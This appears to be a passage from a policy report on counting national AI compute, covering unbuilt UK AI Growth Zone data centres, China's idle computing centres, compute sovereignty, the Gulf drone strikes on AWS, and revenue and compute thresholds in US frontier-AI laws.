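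In January 2026, the government planned to formally launch the unit meant to assess its AI Growth Zones. On 21 April, the minister Kanishka Narayan was still saying that the department "will set up" such a unit, in a written answer to parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026). He may have been repeating old wording. If not, the government had chosen all five of its zones before the unit was working.

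Five zones built to the 500-megawatt minimum would raise the country's capacity from 2 GW to 4.5 GW, which is 1.5 GW short of the target. Some zones could grow well beyond the minimum, but data centres outside the zones probably have to supply part of the total.

### The Guardian's investigation

On 9 March 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into the promised data centres. Its reporter Aisha Down visited Loughton, a town in Essex, where the British cloud company Nscale had said it would have a supercomputer running by the end of the year. She found a working scaffolding yard and no sign of construction, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026).

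Nscale had announced in September 2025 that it had "confirmed" its British investment by buying the site, but land records still listed a different company as the owner. Such records can lag behind a sale, so Nscale may have bought the land anyway. The scaffolding was stronger evidence, because data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build and a company that had not started in March was very unlikely to open by December.

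The government had also issued a press release about a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale. The Guardian found that nobody had signed such a contract.

The newspaper then looked at the "two new datacentres" of CoreWeave, the American cloud company. These turned out to be rented space in existing buildings, one from 2002 and the other from 2015.

Chips in a rented hall do the same work as chips in a new building, so CoreWeave's description is less misleading for a count of AI compute than for a count of buildings or construction. Renting also avoids years of waiting for permits and power. Nscale is taking a similar approach in its own most solid British project, working with Nvidia and the telecoms company BT to install up to 14 megawatts at three existing BT sites. A national total could count the same hall twice, once under its landlord and once under its tenant.

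The Guardian found 24 megawatts in place in Lanarkshire, the Scottish growth zone. The entry test required 500 megawatts but accepted plans for future power, so Lanarkshire did not necessarily break any rule. Still, anyone who took "AI Growth Zone" to mean 500 working megawatts would have overstated the zone's capacity about twentyfold.

The department told the Guardian that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". Ministers were using the commitments as evidence that their policy worked, so somebody needed to check them, even though governments do not normally audit private companies' spending plans and a company that changes its mind about spending its own money owes taxpayers nothing.

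### Loughton after the investigation

The announcement of the Loughton project was unusually detailed. In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain, Microsoft and Nscale said the site would hold 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and draw 50 megawatts, expandable to 90. Those chips amount to roughly 60,000 H100-equivalents, based on the ratio Epoch AI's figures imply for similar chips at Stargate Abilene in Texas. Microsoft was to rent the machines for its cloud service.

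Precise numbers did not make the promise more reliable. The table follows the expected opening date and the state of the site.

| Date | Expected opening | State of the project |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | End of 2026 | Announced, with Microsoft as main customer |
| March 2026 | End of 2026 | Working scaffolding yard |
| April 2026 | Second quarter of 2027 | Still without planning permission |
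| Mid-2026 | 2027 | Planning permission granted, but the grid connection reportedly late |
| September 2026 | Early to mid-2030s on grid power | Yard cleared |
| October 2026 | No firm date | No announced customer |

National Technology News reported the April delay in *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*. In July, Pratty (2026) wrote in *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* that the site was still waiting for its 90-megawatt connection and that Nscale was talking to Bloom Energy, a maker of gas-powered fuel cells, about generating electricity on site. By late September the local network company, UK Power Networks, had reportedly told Nscale that it could not supply enough power until the early to mid-2030s. That put the expected opening at least three years later than it had been twelve months before. UK Power Networks would not comment on an individual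 project, but a spokesperson told the Guardian that many data centres were waiting for work on the national transmission network.

The government had tried to help the Loughton project get planning permission, but the site was short of electricity. Epping Forest District Council approved the building in mid-2026 after the investment minister, Lord Stockwood, wrote to its chief executive urging approval, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit*. The council's officers cited his letter in their decision. Planning permission is a real milestone, but a tracker that moved the project from "announced" to "permitted" that summer would have recorded progress while the opening date was slipping.

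Microsoft then ended its contract. Several newspapers blamed the power supply, but Microsoft gave no public reason, according to IBTimes UK. ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply* quotes the company as saying that the decision "relates to a single site". Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton, was exploring other sources of power, and did not expect "this unfortunate London-wide grid issue" to affect its other contracts. Mint's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's UK AI data centre project* reports that Loughton now has no publicly announced customer.

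Google has reportedly agreed to take capacity at a different Nscale site, in west London. If that site opens before Loughton, Britain could gain some of the computing it expected from Loughton, but a count of the 2025 announcements would not include that capacity.

### Stargate UK and its 8,000 chips

OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced a separate project, Stargate UK, during the same state visit. Press reports commonly described it as a promise of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in north-east England by early 2026, rising to 31,000 later. But in its announcement, quoted by Computer Weekly, Nscale said only that OpenAI would "explore offtake of up to 8,000" chips in the first quarter of 2026, meaning that OpenAI would consider agreeing to use the capacity. As with its earlier pledge of computing for safety research, OpenAI could meet this commitment while delivering very little.

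In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, citing Britain's energy costs and uncertainty about regulation, particularly of copyright. It did not take up the chips it had lined up. Nobody had applied for planning permission or started building for the project at Cobalt Park, its main site near Newcastle. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement. The lack of a visit suggests that the plans were at an early stage, though a visit would have proved little, since Nscale was the partner that builds data centres.

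Asked in parliament about the pause, Narayan said that energy pricing and the regulatory environment had not changed since the government announced the zone. He added that Cobalt Park was talking to other possible customers and that the programme did not depend on any one investor. His first point was a defence against the charge that the government had driven OpenAI away, but it also means that the obstacles OpenAI cited already existed when ministers celebrated the project.

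The government's planned discount on electricity would probably not have removed the cost problem. From April 2027, data centres in growth zones are due to save up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. At 80% load, a 100-megawatt data centre in the North East would save

100 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours × £14 ≈ £9.8 million a year

Matt Evans, of the trade association techUK, told a committee of MPs in June that powering such a data centre costs about four times as much in Britain as in the United States. He also estimated that powering 50 to 75 GW of data centres at the same load would cost about £75 billion a year. That works out at £100 million to £150 million a year for each 100 megawatts, of which £75 million to £112 million is the extra cost of being in Britain. The North East discount would cover roughly a tenth of that extra cost. These are round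 numbers given in a hearing, and companies also choose sites for other reasons, such as keeping data in the country.

### What the promised billions would pay for

The stated sums of money were no more reliable than the opening dates. The government's AI plan of January 2025 cited £14 billion of private commitments, a total based on the companies' own reports. Companies pledged another £31 billion during the state visit in September. Microsoft accounted for about £22 billion of this, and IBTimes UK reports that only half of Microsoft's share was for cloud and AI infrastructure. So at most about £20 billion of the package could have paid for data centres and chips, even if every other company spent its whole pledge on them.

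The growth zones have an investment total of their own. Narayan told parliament that the five zones had "the potential to deliver £28 billion of investment", without a breakdown. Spread over five zones with the minimum power supply, that comes to

£28 billion ÷ 2,500 MW ≈ £11 million per MW

Loughton's estimated cost was much higher, at about £2 billion for 50 megawatts:

£2 billion ÷ 50 MW = £40 million per MW

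At that rate, £28 billion would pay for 700 megawatts. If Loughton's £2 billion covered the full 90 megawatts, £28 billion would pay for about 1,260 megawatts, still only half of the zones' minimum supply.

The gap may simply reflect differences in what the two figures include. Loughton's price probably includes its chips, whereas the zones' total may cover only buildings and power equipment, or only the first stage of each zone. Outsiders cannot check this without a breakdown of the figures.

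In November 2025 the government had said its policies would unlock up to £100 billion for the programme. The larger figure may include zones the government had not yet chosen, so the two figures are not directly comparable, and neither records money spent.

The North East zone still has plans besides Stargate UK. Clark and colleagues describe a £10 billion campus at Blyth that could hold up to ten data centres. In June 2026 a witness told MPs that a 1 GW development there was still in planning. If these are the same project, it would cost about £10 million per megawatt, close to the average for the five zones.

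### The queue for electricity

Britain's pipeline looked even larger when measured by grid requests. In June, the energy regulator Ofgem reported that 315 data centres were in the queue for grid connections totalling 73 GW, according to the Guardian. Britain's total electricity demand peaks at about 45 GW, and the government's 2030 target for data centres is 6 GW.

MPs heard sharply different views of the queue that month. In the record of the hearing, the Environmental Audit Committee's *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026), Evans calls some of the demand figures "laughable" and puts the actual market at 1.5 to 2 GW, moving towards 3 GW. Dawn Childs, who runs one data centre company and is a director of another, said developers would build for existing British customers such as banks, but that "large-scale AI data centres will not be built" because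 power costs too much.

Oliver Hayes, of the environmental charity Global Action Plan, disagreed. He said Ofgem had examined an earlier count of 50 GW and found that 20 GW of it had final investment decisions. He also pointed to large projects well advanced in planning, including one of 600 MW in east London.

Each witness had an interest in the answer. Established operators compete with newcomers for connections, so they gain if the regulator clears speculative projects out of the queue. Hayes campaigns on the environmental damage data centres cause, which looks worse if more are coming. His 20 GW is hard to reconcile with a market of about 2 GW, and if it comes from what developers told Ofgem, it has the same weakness as the investment totals. But Childs's prediction may also be too strong. She based it partly on a claim that power for a 100-megawatt data centre costs £250 million a year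 more in Britain than elsewhere. That difference alone is more than the entire bill Evans's figures imply.

Evans told the committee that the growth zones had unintentionally encouraged speculative requests. Goodhart's law would predict this. The government made a large grid connection the main qualification for a zone and offered zones priority for further connections, which gave developers an extra reason to join the queue.

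Officials have since tried to make a connection request better evidence that a project will be built. The government said in November 2025 that it would remove speculative projects from the queue and give some of the freed capacity to growth zones. Ofgem has proposed charging data centres between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. A 500-megawatt project would have to pay between £119 million and £356 million, which should deter landowners without financing. The charge would not have helped at Loughton, where the developer wanted the power but the network could not supply it.

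### What Parliament has asked

Parliament's early questions were mostly about whether Britain had enough computing capacity and how much energy and water it would use. In April the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee opened its hearing *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) on the premise that British capacity was growing but still well behind that of the United States and China. Witnesses cast doubt on the pipeline of promised data centres during the Environmental Audit Committee's investigation into sustainability.

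Responsibility for the promises also became less clear. After Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer, the new government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that members of the Lords, parliament's upper house, pressed ministers on the AI and science funding and strategy that the department had run.

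In October the government introduced a voluntary Data Centre Covenant. Developers that pass its "strict tests" can get a grid connection sooner if their project counts as strategic. The most important projects may generate their own power while they wait for a connection, which is what Nscale hopes to do at Loughton. Clark and colleagues summarise the tests as concerning benefits to local communities, such as environmental standards and investment in skills. The tests could therefore make a project more acceptable to its neighbours without making it more likely to open.

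*Zoned Out*, an October 2026 report by the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption, found that 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, both after choosing those groups' areas as growth zones. This means the people making the promises were also the government's main source of advice about them. The percentage is not evidence of wrongdoing, because companies that build data centres need to meet ministers. Spotlight wants the government to halt new zones and AI data centres until stricter rules are in place, and to publish impact assessments for the existing zones.

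On 23 November the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry that addresses the counting problem more directly, titled "Future of UK Compute in the Age of AI" according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Business Quarter reports that the committee will assess how robust the private investment commitments are and how risky it is to rely on projects that have not reached construction or operation. It will also ask whether Britain's main problem is too little computing capacity or too little access to the capacity it already has, and what "sovereign AI" should mean in a country that depends on American companies and foreign chips. The committee scheduled its first hearing for 24 November and is accepting written evidence until 15 January 2027.

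## What does a count of chips or megawatts leave out?

A simple count of chips or megawatts does not show how much of its AI compute a country could use in an emergency. Even if plenty is operational, the chips may be unsuitable for the work, a foreign company may control them, or an attack may disable them. The count also leaves out whether the country depends on imports to replace them.

### Idle data centres in China

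China is the best-documented case of unused capacity. At the peak of its building boom, from late 2023 to early 2024, companies and local governments announced more than 500 data centre projects, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* The national "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme encouraged them to build in western provinces, where electricity is cheap.

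By 2025 many of the new centres had few customers. Reuters reported that July that utilisation was about 20–30%, citing four sources (Malay Mail, 2025). State investment in such centres had risen tenfold in 2024, to 24.7 billion yuan (about $3.4 billion). But Reuters counted more than 100 cancelled projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

Later figures are only slightly higher. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, estimated that China's AI computing centres supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion. A card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour, so utilisation was

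1.4 billion ÷ 3.8 billion ≈ 37%

These numbers come from *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. It also cites an estimate of about 30% from a research institute belonging to the server maker Inspur.

CAICT's figure probably does not cover the whole country. One chip provides 8,760 card-hours a year, so 3.8 billion card-hours amount to about 434,000 chips. Pilz and colleagues' supercomputer dataset implied that China had at least 550,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025. Many Chinese chips are slower than an H100, so the number of chips would be higher. CAICT may have left out chips that large technology companies keep for their own use, which are probably the busiest.

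### Five meanings of utilisation

A report by the bank JPMorgan repeated a much higher estimate, that up to 80% of China's data centres might be idle. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), whose title calls China's computing surplus a false problem, objects that this figure lumps AI centres together with ordinary ones. It adds that people in the industry use "utilisation" in at least five ways:

| Measure | Question it answers |
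|---|---|
| Rack-up rate | How many of the racks contain equipment? |
| Power-on rate | Does the installed equipment run continuously? |
| GPU utilisation | How hard do the running chips work? |
| Effective training utilisation | How much training gets done, after time lost to crashes and to chips waiting for one another? |
| Commercial utilisation | How much of the computing turns into real business? |

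The choice can change a result several times over. At one centre in a western Chinese city, less than half of the racks had equipment in them, and the installed servers were less than 30% utilised. Multiplying the two gives the share of the planned capacity in use:

0.5 × 0.3 = 15% at most

An official could truthfully call this centre almost half full, and an investor could call it 85% idle. It cost more than 30 million yuan (about $4 million) a year to run.

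### Shortage and surplus at the same time

While western centres stood idle, China's leading AI companies ran short of computing power. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported in April that developers and cloud companies were limiting their services and raising prices. Alibaba's chief executive said that hardly any chips in its cloud servers were idle.

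The spare chips could not easily relieve the shortage. Many of the new centres are too small to train a large model, and running a finished model for the public takes fast connections to users, who mostly live in the east. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that remote centres lacked fibre-optic cables and skilled staff. Liang (2026) also blames incompatible software in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*. Demand had also changed. Sixth Tone reports that only about 10% of the 144 companies that registered to develop language models in 2024 were still investing heavily in training them.

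Local governments kept building data centres partly because of how their superiors judge them. Huxiu explained in a September commentary that officials report money invested, racks installed and total computing power, while companies care about hours of use and the cost of each answer a model gives. This is a clear case of Goodhart's law, since a data centre that nobody uses still raises all three of the officials' figures.

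The same commentary makes a related mistake when it says that the northern city of Ulanqab expanded more than tenfold, from 1.2 gigawatts in 2025 to 12.5 gigawatts in June 2026. The first figure covers only operating capacity, while the second includes planned data centres.

### How Beijing responded

China's state planner began a nationwide review in early 2025. It banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. One of Reuters' sources said it also planned to require new projects to have a purchase agreement and a minimum utilisation rate. The Strategist reports that Beijing set a target of at least 60% utilisation and ruled out new large centres in cities where existing ones operate below 50%. From November 2025, centres using Chinese chips could get up to half off their electricity bills. Large projects now need central approval before construction starts, according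 to Inc. Russia, summarising Bloomberg's reporting.

The government also wants to connect public computing centres into a national cloud by 2028 and sell their spare capacity. This would help more with small jobs that can wait than with training, because the centres use a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips that engineers struggle to combine, and long distances slow any work that spans several sites.

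It is too early to tell whether these measures have worked. CAICT's 37% is an average for 2025, when most of the measures were new. In November 2026 speakers at a Shanghai conference still called the mismatch severe. One of them, Zheng Zheng of a local network company, said that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time", according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. He warned that a chip can be installed and allocated to a customer without doing productive work. An operator could therefore reach the required 60% by giving computing away or running pointless jobs.

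Idle centres may still become useful. Sixth Tone compares them to the fibre-optic cables that American companies laid in the 1990s. By some estimates, 85–95% of the cable lay unused after the dot-com crash, but it later carried traffic for Google and Netflix. The comparison probably fits the buildings and power connections better than the chips, which become outdated within a few years.

### Who controls the computing?

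In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu break a country's control over its AI compute into three questions: how much compute is on its territory, which countries the companies that own the data centres come from, and which countries the chip suppliers come from.

A Microsoft data centre in London with Nvidia chips would be British by location but American by owner and chip supplier. Each of these affects what the British government could do. British courts and inspectors have power over the data centre because it is in Britain. Because the owner is American, the US government could order it to stop serving a customer, and US law can already compel it to hand over data it stores abroad. China has similar laws. The chip supplier matters mostly for the future, since it controls replacements and software updates.

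The researchers applied these questions to nine large cloud companies. They counted 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in only 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware for training models. A study of the largest companies leaves out smaller national providers, so it will tend to overstate foreign control. The researchers acknowledge that European providers matter within Europe, though they are minor worldwide.

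A count by territory can also miss computing that a country uses abroad. Chinese companies rent a lot of computing in Southeast Asia. Huxiu's September commentary puts total investment in data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor at $49 billion, a third of it with Chinese backing. American export rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but according to the commentary they do not stop engineers in China from using such chips over the internet. A count by territory would credit this computing to Malaysia, although much of it serves Chinese developers. The commentary adds that this loophole is narrowing, so China could lose the access with no change in its domestic chip count.

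British MPs raised a similar worry in July 2026. In *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned that Britain risked "having its access cut off at the whim of its partners". The committee pointed to recent American restrictions on some AI models. Those restrictions show that an ally may limit access to AI, but they concern models rather than computing, so a country that owned every chip on its soil could still lose access to an American model.

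Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI market as giving countries more control. It found that these products can increase a country's control over its computing and data, but often change how it depends on foreign companies instead of ending that dependence. A government might own the building and hold the encryption keys but still rely on the seller for chips and updates.

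### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes came days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

AWS confirmed that drones directly hit two of its three availability zones in the Emirates and that a strike near a site in Bahrain damaged equipment there. *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026) lists virtual servers, storage and databases among the disrupted services. Some of the damage came from water used to put out fires. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments.

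Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that one can take over when another fails, which works well against ordinary accidents. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of a long failure in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing at least two would be about 3 in 10,000. But a war can hit every zone in a country at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans, which assume that only one zone will fail, failed when two were lost together.

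Some of the losses were permanent. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which made the whole region unavailable. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of the three zones in the Emirates, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). It was still repairing the other two Emirati zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

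Customers who had moved or backed up their data did much better. After the first strike, AWS advised customers to leave Bahrain, and most did before the region failed. In the Emirates, most customers restored their operations in other regions, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*. Customers who had stored data only in Bahrain lost it.

The reports describe ordinary cloud services, so they do not show how much AI compute the two countries lost. But AI chips depend on the same buildings, power and cooling. A February count of cloud regions would have included Bahrain's, without distinguishing a site within drone range from one in Norway.

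Ten data centres in different places are harder to destroy than one campus with the same number of chips, but both add the same amount to a national total. The largest campuses are also the easiest for analysts, and presumably enemies, to find in satellite images.

### Dependence on imported equipment

Few countries could replace lost chips on their own. Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their most advanced chips. According to Caixin, the factories TSMC is building for such chips will not start production until 2027 or 2028. An earthquake or blockade in Taiwan would therefore affect the supply of almost every country at once, including the United States.

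China has tried hardest to escape this dependence, and it still falls short. Huxiu's September commentary estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while Chinese buyers want at least 4.2 million. That leaves a gap of

(4.2 − 2.6) ÷ 4.2 ≈ 38%

The commentary does not explain how it estimated demand, so the gap could be considerably larger or smaller.

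AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from three companies: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Memory was scarce in 2026 because AI data centres were buying so much of it. Factories that can make processors still cannot finish AI chips without high-bandwidth memory.

Electrical equipment is another weak point. The United States has more AI compute than any other country but imports most of its large power transformers. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) lists stalled US-China trade talks among the threats to American data centres.

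An interruption in supply does little immediate harm, because installed chips keep working, but the damage builds up as they fail or become outdated. If a country has to replace a fifth of its chips every year, two years without imports would leave it with 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its useful chips, while countries that could still buy new ones would have moved further ahead. Dependence on imports therefore matters more for forecasts of next year's compute than for a count of this year's.

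### A worked example of usable compute

A simple formula can adjust a country's total for utilisation and control:

usable compute = installed compute × utilisation × share under domestic control

Two invented countries show how much difference this can make. Installed compute is in H100-equivalents.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 70% |
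| Share under domestic control | 40% | 80% |
| Usable compute | 60,000 | 112,000 |

Country A has two and a half times as many chips, but Country B has almost twice as much usable compute.

This result depends on why Country A's chips are idle. If they lack software, staff or network connections, it is correct to leave them out of the formula. If they work and only lack customers, the government could use them in an emergency. Busy chips can also switch to more urgent work. Caixin reports that Alibaba's AI unit suspended non-essential operations over the Chinese New Year holiday to free computing for its models. Suppose both countries could put 90% of their chips to urgent use. Country A would then have 500,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 180,000 and Country B 200,000 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 144,000, so Country A would be ahead again.

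National averages can also hide which chips are busy. Country A controls 200,000 of its chips. If those run at 10% and the foreign-owned ones at about 43%, the national average is 30%. But the country then has only 20,000 H100-equivalents of its own doing useful work, a third of what the formula gives. China's idle government-backed centres and fully booked company ones suggest such differences in utilisation are common.

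### Would an ally's computing do just as well?

The formula is too strict because it gives no credit for foreign-owned computing. Most countries have used American cloud companies for years without losing access. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that no country can be completely self-sufficient in AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics* mentions that countries can rely on American companies and manage the dependence politically. It notes that even the British intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5 reportedly store secrets on Amazon's platform.

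The Gulf strikes strengthen this argument. Customers in Bahrain and the Emirates recovered because they could move to data centres in other countries. A national cloud with all its machines inside the country would have had nowhere to move them.

One way to include allies is to count foreign-owned compute at the probability, p, that it would remain available in a crisis:

Country A: 150,000 × (0.4 + 0.6p)

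Country B: 140,000 × (0.8 + 0.2p)

Country A has more compute on average if p is above about 84%. A government with serious doubts about its allies would therefore prefer Country B's position. However, nobody can measure p, and Country A also faces a large risk that the average doesn't show. It would have 150,000 H100-equivalents if its partners kept their word, but only 60,000 if they all withdrew.

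Some uses need local control even if p is high. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) advises Britain not to compete in training the most advanced models, and to combine state-controlled computing with private computing in Britain and computing abroad. It argues that some health, finance and national security data should not leave the country, and that essential public services need computing that no other government can switch off. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, similarly proposes that countries keep a small amount of computing under their own control, mainly by pooling it with others, as a fallback in case a supplier withdraws.

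How much computing a country needs depends on what it is for. A hospital system that runs a finished model may need a few hundred chips close by, while a university training a model for research can probably rent chips from an allied country and wait if access fails. Governments would learn more by listing their essential services and the computing each would need in a crisis than by comparing their national total with another country's.

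## Is financial strength a sign of safety or of capacity?

Revenue and spending are among the easiest things to find out about an AI company. Auditors check the accounts of listed companies, and revenue is easier to compare between companies than safety frameworks are. Money also pays for safety tests and data centres. Lawmakers therefore use revenue to decide which developers should face the strictest safety rules, and analysts use capital spending (money put into long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) to forecast computing capacity. But a rich company can still neglect safety, and a company that plans to spend billions can end up spending less.

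### Which developers must show that they are ready

Three American states have laws on the most advanced AI models, and all three use the same two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. California's law came first. *California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the same developer. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model, or started to, and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting companies under common control.

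| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue | Main duties above the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million | The same, plus register and share the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million | The same as California, plus register and pay for a yearly independent audit |
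| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks |

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It exempts universities in the state doing academic research. Illinois's governor signed its law on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of these developers. The audits start in 2028.

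The compute threshold is high. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If 100,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed, reaching the threshold would take

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) mistakenly gives an earlier bill's threshold in operations per second instead of total operations. A machine running at that speed would need about 100 billion H100s.

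In California, a developer that passes only the compute threshold has much lighter duties. It must report serious incidents and publish a short report on each new model, with details such as the model's release date, intended uses and supported languages. A reader could learn almost nothing about safety readiness from that report.

Larger developers don't have to prove much either. The Assembly committee notes that SB 53 sets no standards for the disclosures and only requires companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare portal probably would not have counted.

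### Why lawmakers chose these numbers

California's legislature wanted to cover the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The revenue threshold began at $100 million. The committee lists the increase to $500 million, along with the removal of mandatory audits, among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The final figure therefore came from bargaining, and nobody has shown that a developer becomes more dangerous when its revenue passes that amount.

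New York's law originally set a minimum compute cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the new definition of a large developer depends on revenue.

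*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that a threshold based on compute or training cost will not separate start-ups from large companies, since both try to build powerful models, while revenue identifies companies that can afford heavier regulation. The firm invests in start-ups that a revenue threshold would spare. Its argument is still reasonable if the aim is to share out the costs of regulation, but it does not show that smaller companies are safer.

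Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, argues instead that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is no less risky when a small company trains it. The post adds that the $500 million threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI, and that about 9,100 American companies reach it. This second problem is mostly theoretical, since a bank or supermarket chain would also have to train a frontier model to be covered, and the post expects such companies to license one instead.

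Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, partly because he thought a focus on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that kept the same compute threshold and added one for revenue. The legislature conceded in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might in future pose catastrophic risks that need further legislation.

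### Whom the thresholds miss

The American laws impose their strictest duties only on developers that pass both thresholds, so a company can avoid those duties by falling short of either one.

A revenue threshold excludes developers funded by investors rather than sales. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a frontier model before earning $500 million a year, it would have to file only the short report and any incident reports with California. A threshold based on AI research spending would cover such a company, but that spending would be harder to audit than revenue.

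Using last year's revenue also causes a delay. A developer whose revenue grew from $400 million in 2027 to $5 billion in 2028 would become a large developer only in January 2029. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would then give the developer another 90 days before its duty to hire an auditor began.

The compute threshold also has a gap, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls the "distillation loophole". Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and another company uses its outputs to train a smaller one with 3 × 10²⁵. The smaller model may have many of the same abilities. If regulators count only its own training, it falls below the American threshold but above the European one. Maldonado adds that newer reasoning models use much of their computing when they answer questions, and the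 thresholds don't count this.

The compute threshold may also cover too many models over time. The Biden administration first used 10²⁶ in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

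The EU's threshold is ten times lower and creates a presumption that a developer can try to rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that the EU can also designate models below the threshold that pose a systemic risk. The criteria include a model's test results, its energy use and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. This should catch some models that a threshold alone would miss, but it leaves more to the regulator's judgment, and developers may not know in advance whether the strictest rules apply to them.

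The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large AI companies as organisations, much as American law already regulates banks and insurers, instead of individual models. The 2026 break-ins support this idea because they resulted more from failures in the companies' procedures than from failures in any one model. Such rules would still need to define which companies count as large.

### Do richer companies get better safety grades?

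Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, yet it got a D+ in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index. xAI got a failing grade, although it runs Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's database of data centres.

Among the four companies with the highest grades, the richer ones generally scored worse. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, and Meta had about $200 billion. OpenAI had roughly $13 billion, and Anthropic had less.

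| Company | Rank by 2025 revenue | Rank by safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | 1 | 3 |
| Meta | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 1 |

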